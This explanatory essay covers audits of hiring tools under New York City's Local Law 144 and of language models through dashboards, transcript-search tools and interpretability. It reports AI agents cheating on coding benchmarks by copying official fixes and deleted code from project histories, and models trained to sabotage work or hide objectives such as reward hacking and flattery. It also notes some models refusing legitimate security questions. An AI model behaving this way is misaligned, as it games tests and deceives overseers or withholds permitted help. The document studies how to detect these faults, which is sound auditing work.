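The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

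People who noticed a problem with a hiring tool often had no way to report it to the department with the authority to act. When the Comptroller's staff called New York City's general helpline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

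That body also made little use of its authority. *Null Compliance* says that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that it did have this power and rarely used it. They also report that the department didn't follow up its few enforcement actions to make sure that companies had fixed the problems. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits for employers and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

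The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found. The first refusal is especially hard to defend, because if most calls go to the wrong office, the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many employers break the law.

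### Does publication lead to correction?

Critics of transparency argue that a published display can create an appearance of accountability while nothing changes. Gerchick and colleagues mention the term "audit washing" for this concern. Local Law 144 gives these critics plenty of support. Early news reports said the law made companies prove that their software was free from bias, but it never required this. An employer can cite its table and the city can cite the law without making an applicant rejected by a biased tool any better off.

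Employers are known to have reacted mostly by avoiding publicity. Some paid for audits and kept them private, and one took its report down, though it may also have stopped using the tool. *Null Compliance* reports that another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. That may protect New York applicants from a faulty tool without fixing it. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

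Publication did help to correct the city's enforcement. The department took the 32 companies it reviewed from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. Because the audits were public, the Comptroller's staff could repeat the department's review, find the problems it had missed and publish the comparison. The department then promised changes. Unlike in the employers' case, the Comptroller had a duty to look, the skill to judge what it found and a standard to judge it by, and the department had to answer. A job seeker reading the same tables has none of these advantages.

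*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a study of gaps in AI audit tools, concludes that audits are far from certain to lead to accountability. Besides new tools, it calls for investment in the audit community, standards for communicating results, and possibly advocacy for particular policies. For Local Law 144, the most useful additions would be inexpensive. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them together in a standard format and keep the old ones available. Anyone could then check whether a low ratio had improved a year later.

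The city has become more active in 2026, though it isn't yet clear that this extends to bias audits. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, describes more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. It lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities, alongside prices and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The city's oversight of its own systems has a similar weakness to its oversight of employers. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), a state audit found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, so a tool an agency doesn't report won't appear on any list for others to check.

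## Auditing large language models with dashboards

Hiring tools and loan models usually work from a fixed list of features, so an auditor can shuffle the values of one feature, such as income, or compare error rates between groups. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes in text of almost any length and replies with text. A conversation has no fixed features to shuffle, and deciding whether an answer is wrong often takes judgement. Many language models also work as agents that search the web, run programs and edit files over many steps to complete a task.

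Auditors of large language models mainly use test scores, transcripts (the full record of what a model wrote and did) and measurements of the network's internal values. Public dashboards mostly show scores, which are the quickest to read.

### The Systemic Risk Index

The EU's AI Act requires companies to test general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, but it doesn't name the tests. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard of such tests for readers without technical training. It rates 18 models, giving safer ones higher scores, on four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, manipulation of large numbers of people, and loss of human control over the model.

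The ratings draw on 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with scoring rules. A model may have seen public questions during training, so its answers to the original wording don't count. Instead, the researchers' software rewords each question, changes its tone, reframes it or asks the model to reconsider its answer. It also places the question in an invented workplace with documents and earlier messages.

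Readers can choose how the dashboard combines the results. The average view counts the answers to all these versions, while the worst-case view counts only the lowest score for each question. If a model refuses a dangerous request in every version but one, its average stays high but its worst case is zero. All 18 models scored lower in the worst-case view, by 14 to 37 points. Four of them show the range:

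| Model | Average | Worst case | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Gemma and Llama look equally safe on average, but Llama is much more likely to give way to some version of a request.

Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that independently has a 90% chance of refusing each of five versions will refuse all five only 59% of the time, so its score would fall from 90 to 59 without any particular weakness. The lower score is still relevant because someone looking for dangerous help can ask more than once. But it depends on how many versions the testers tried, so readers can't compare it with a worst-case score from a different test.

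A slider brings in the model's general capability, since the risk depends on what a model can do as well as on how it behaves:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability from an outside index, and w is the weight that the reader sets. Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, and another is less safe but also much less capable:

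| Weight w | s = 80, c = 60 | s = 60, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 69 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 |

The less safe model overtakes the other once w passes about 0.3. At w = 1, the score ignores behaviour and measures only how weak a model is. The slider shows how much a ranking depends on w, but test results cannot establish which value is right.

### What the ratings leave out

Readers can expand each risk to see the benchmarks behind it, and some benchmarks are narrower than the name of the risk suggests. The rating for loss of control uses only one benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power, resources or survival. A model could choose the reassuring answers and still behave badly when it works as an agent.

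Another benchmark, which the dashboard displays but leaves out of the overall ranking, measures how often models answer legitimate security questions. The companies' order on it is almost the reverse of their overall order. Anthropic's models came first overall but scored only 54.6 here, while Mistral's came last and scored 98.8. Some of the difference in safety ratings may therefore arise because the higher-rated models refuse more requests of every kind.

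The grading has weaknesses too. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, grade answers to questions that have no fixed solution. Their grades matched those of human graders nearly as well as the humans' grades matched each other. But the human check covered only about 95 answers, too few to rule out a small bias towards the graders' own companies, which top the ranking. A person who compared 96 rewritten questions with the originals judged that 83% still tested the same harm. Only 67% of the manipulation questions did, so some of the low scores for manipulation may reflect changed questions.

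Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and rate 13 statements about it. Twenty agreed that they understood what the score represents, but only ten agreed that they understood what it does not represent. Twelve agreed that the dashboard makes clear that one overall score isn't enough to call a company safe. These ratings measure how well a small group of volunteers felt they understood the dashboard, so some of the 20 might have failed a test on the score's meaning.

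Companies also publish test results for their own models. According to Emmerson and colleagues, they typically decide internally which benchmarks to include and how to combine them. Readers can't move a slider to see how other choices would change the results, and they can compare two companies' figures only if both ran the same test in the same way. The Systemic Risk Index uses the same questions for every model, and its code and results are public, so a critic can rerun it with other benchmarks.

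A company can examine a model before anyone outside has access to it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports, for example, that the company's published assessment of Claude 4 includes behaviour that one of its own auditing programs found before release. An outside auditor can use such an assessment, but should ask which tests the company ran and which it left out.

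### Searching thousands of transcripts

A score doesn't show how a model earned it. Average pass rates can hide important differences, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The transcript usually shows whether an agent failed a task because it lacked the skill, because it refused, or because someone set up the test computer wrongly.

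Audits of large language models can produce far too much text for people to read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case study in which nine models attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. If the transcripts averaged 10,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 4,260 hours, or more than two working years. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found it infeasible to read every transcript when it looked for agents that cheated on tests. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, language models read the transcripts first.

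CAISI built its system on Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running tests. A companion program, Inspect Scout, searches the transcripts. The user writes a question, and a language model answers it for every transcript. One example question from UK AISI is whether a faulty set-up kept the agent from completing its task. For simpler searches, the program matches fixed text patterns. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, users can then explore the results visually and check the program's answers against human labels.

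Docent, from the research group Transluce, also sorts what it finds. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a language model reads each transcript and describes any attempt to open files that don't exist. It then groups these descriptions by cause. A coding agent writes the analysis, and the screen shows each step with its instructions and results.

Transluce used Docent to find out why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on the Terminal-Bench benchmark. According to Transluce's account on the 3Blue1Brown website, the newer model ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one. Transluce attributes the lower score to these time-outs rather than to weaker ability. A developer who saw only the scores would have looked for the wrong problem, though users who need quick results might still prefer the older model.

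Petri, a tool from Anthropic, produces new transcripts to search. It turns short instructions into long conversations with the model being audited, scores each conversation for worrying or bizarre behaviour, and gives the auditor a summary. Its results depend on the starting instructions, just as a fairness table depends on the groups chosen for comparison.

### Finding faults that nobody has described

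A language model that searches transcripts can miss a problem if nobody has told it what to look for. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix software bugs. Some agents had looked through a project's history and copied the official fix. When the researchers showed one of these actions to Claude Opus 4.6, it described the action as "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report of the exploit.

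Their tool, Hodoscope, doesn't classify actions as good or bad. It splits transcripts into single actions, and a language model summarises each one in two lines without project names. The program then places similar summaries close together on a map and compares groups of transcripts, such as those from different models:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p)

Here f_g(p) is how densely group g's actions cluster at point p, K is the number of groups, and the sum covers every other group h. The map is red wherever group g does something more often than the others. The reviewer clicks on points in a red area, reads the actions and decides whether they are a problem.

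A red area on the map revealed a previously unknown fault in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from a project. The removed code was still in the project's history, and one model, MiniMax-M2.5, kept accessing that history. After the makers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

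Zhong and colleagues also calculated how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of cheating:

| Benchmark | Hodoscope's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench (tasks that agents can pass only by cheating) | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

The researchers used fixed rules to decide which actions counted as cheating, so these numbers are for a reviewer who recognises cheating on sight. They were also the reviewers in their own case studies, and two of the three faults were already known. The method works less well when every group misbehaves equally often. If all the models had copied the old code at the same rate, the map would have had no red area to investigate.

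### Do transcript displays improve review?

Several tools turn a long transcript into a diagram. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) reports on 3,973 attempts by software agents. The tool reduced logs averaging 35,664 lines to graphs averaging about 35 points, each linked to the original text. These figures show that the graphs are compact, but not that they help reviewers find more faults.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar display with fourteen researchers, who each reviewed two long research projects that an agent had carried out. They had a plain transcript and the agent's files for both projects. For one project they also had Atlas, which shows the agent's decisions as a tree, including the options it postponed or ruled out. The transcript contained the same decisions, but participants struggled to find them there. Their median rating for how well they could understand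 the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Workload was also lower with Atlas, at 8.8 rather than 12.0 on a 20-point scale.

Nobody tested whether the participants understood the decisions correctly, and some found the two displays about equally useful for judging whether the agent's findings were sound. One person who later used Atlas in their own work did correct a mistake. A summary had suggested that an experiment had succeeded, but the tree showed that the agent had never obtained the right data. A better study would plant errors like this and count how many people notice them with each display.

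Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether an audit found planted faults. They prepared five models at Anthropic and trained three of them to damage the company's work. Petri tested all five, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. A researcher who reviews models for Anthropic then had two hours with the results and identified all five correctly, mainly by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

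Petri had almost always rated the individual transcripts correctly, but combining thousands of ratings hid the evidence. If 20 of 2,000 conversations score 9 out of 10 for worrying behaviour and the others average 2, the overall average is 2.07, which a harmless model with slightly odd habits could also get.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that such audits still need a person. But this was one exercise with one expert, and the faulty models had not been trained to hide what they did. The result may also depend as much on the summary as on the person. Another program might have found the same evidence if given a list with the worst transcripts at the top, just as the worst-case view of the Systemic Risk Index separates models with equal averages.

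### Checking an agent's actions one by one

Reading a model's text isn't enough if another program acts on a different part of its output. In *Spatial Action Review*, Mohinta and Cardona (2026) built a dashboard for a model that analyses electron microscope images of cells. The model answers a question about the mitochondria in an image and separately marks a point on each one it detects. A scientist might read the answer while the next program uses the points, for example to decide which part of the image to outline.

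The dashboard counts the points as reliable if they hit at least half of the mitochondria that experts marked. It sorted 541 images as follows:

| | Reliable points | Unreliable points |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 124 | 148 |
| Wrong answer | 107 | 162 |

Mohinta and Cardona call the 148 cases in the top right "silent failures", because someone who checks only the answer would approve them. They make up 27.4% of all images and 54.4% of those with a right answer. A right answer was weak evidence that the points were reliable, since they were reliable in 45.6% of cases with a right answer and 39.8% of those with a wrong one.

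Higher accuracy can make the problem worse. In a separate comparison on 753 images, training a model on example answers raised its accuracy from 43.7% to 50.6%, but the share of silent failures also rose, from 33.6% to 38.1%, because more of the bad points came with a right answer.

A reviewer can select the silent failures, open an image and see the model's points next to the experts' marks. The reviewer then accepts the points, sends the image to an expert, holds it for a stricter check or reports a fault in the model. The dashboard stores this decision with the reliability standard in force at the time, so an auditor can later see why someone approved a bad result.

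Mohinta and Cardona haven't yet measured whether reviewers make better decisions with the dashboard. The dashboard also relies on images that experts have already marked. With new images, the reviewer would see the model's points but would have to find the mitochondria without help, so the dashboard is better suited to testing a model before use than to supervising it afterwards.

### Looking up internal features

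Auditors can also search the network's internal features for tendencies that don't appear in transcripts. Neuronpedia is a public website with pages for many of these features in open language models. A page typically shows a short label written by another model, the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and the words that the feature makes the model more or less likely to write next. Visitors can enter their own text to see whether the feature responds. This helps them check the label, because the top passages alone can suggest a convincing but wrong interpretation, as they did for BERT.

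Auditors rarely know which feature's page to open, so they usually ask the model ordinary questions, list the features that become active and look for any that seem unrelated to the topic. If features for government regulation became active during a conversation about cooking, for example, an auditor could ask the model about regulation and see whether its answers were slanted.

Such lists take training to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces a method that turns a model's internal numbers directly into sentences. When Claude had to complete a couplet, for instance, the sentences described it planning to end the line with "rabbit". More auditors can understand a sentence than a list of features, but a fluent sentence can be wrong, so they still need to test it against what the model does.

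### The search for a hidden objective

In an exercise that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, four teams investigated a language model without knowing what was wrong with it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and the researchers had also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The exercise shows that people can uncover a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to show which tools help most, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

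Anthropic therefore gave the same exercise to an AI agent, which can start over any number of times. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first idea, so the researchers ran many copies at once and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. In one attempt, the agent suspected from internal features that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this with a test. Anthropic found that tools for examining internal features and for searching the training data were key to success. But the researchers had developed the agent on this exercise, so it may do worse on others.

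Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing references, and was trained not to disclose it. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
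|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose first words are already fixed | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal numbers meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the auditing agent had to write its own prompts for the same methods, it did no better than with chat alone. Tools based on sparse autoencoders, which find internal features like those on Neuronpedia, gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it could also see the internal features. With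 several other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier finding that internal features were key, but how a model acquired its fault may explain much of the difference. Some models in *AuditBench* learned their behaviour from documents describing it, a method inspired by Marks and colleagues' exercise, while others learned it from example conversations. Tools that examine or change a model's internal numbers raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group of document-trained models. They made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models, and did slightly worse than chat on models trained more strongly not to confess. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that develops a fault by accident.

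A tool can also reveal good evidence that the agent fails to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, internal features pointed to the format of programming competitions, a strong clue that the model cheated on programming tests. The agent missed it and asked general questions about puzzles. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and often pursued suspicions that came from the summaries. Similarly, ready-made charts led practitioners in Kaur and colleagues' experiment to spend less time on the model.

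The agent in *AuditBench* used a small language model, and stronger agents may use the same tools better. The results also may not apply to people, since agents have weaknesses of their own, such as losing track during a long investigation.

### When AI agents do most of the reading

If AI agents read the transcripts, the dashboard has to help people check the agents' work. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 transcripts and flags 40. A person can read those 40 and count the false alarms. To estimate how many cases the agent missed, the person also needs to read a random sample of the other 4,960, so the dashboard can't display only the flagged ones. If the sample contains 100 transcripts and all are harmless, the share of missed cases could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or almost 150 transcripts.

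People also need to get from a conclusion to its evidence quickly. A sentence such as "the agent completed the experiment" should link to the place in the transcript where it did so. The studies of over-reliance suggest that many people won't follow these links when the summary sounds plausible, so a company could require its reviewers to open a few of the linked passages, including some that the agent considered unimportant, before they sign an audit.

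Agents read faster than people and may come to make fewer mistakes, so people may become unnecessary for finding evidence. It is less clear that agents can replace them in deciding what counts as a fault. Hodoscope can show that one model searches project histories unusually often, for example, but whether this is cheating depends on what the test was for. The chain of oversight described earlier also requires someone with authority to act on a finding, and an agent's report doesn't give anyone that authority.

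Docent can keep people involved by having them approve each reading step before it runs. This takes much less time than reading transcripts, but the reviewer has to notice what a step leaves out. For example, if the coding agent selects only completed attempts, the analysis can't reveal that a model keeps running out of time. Users can also set Docent to approve every step automatically, and the screen will then show a complete audit that nobody has checked.
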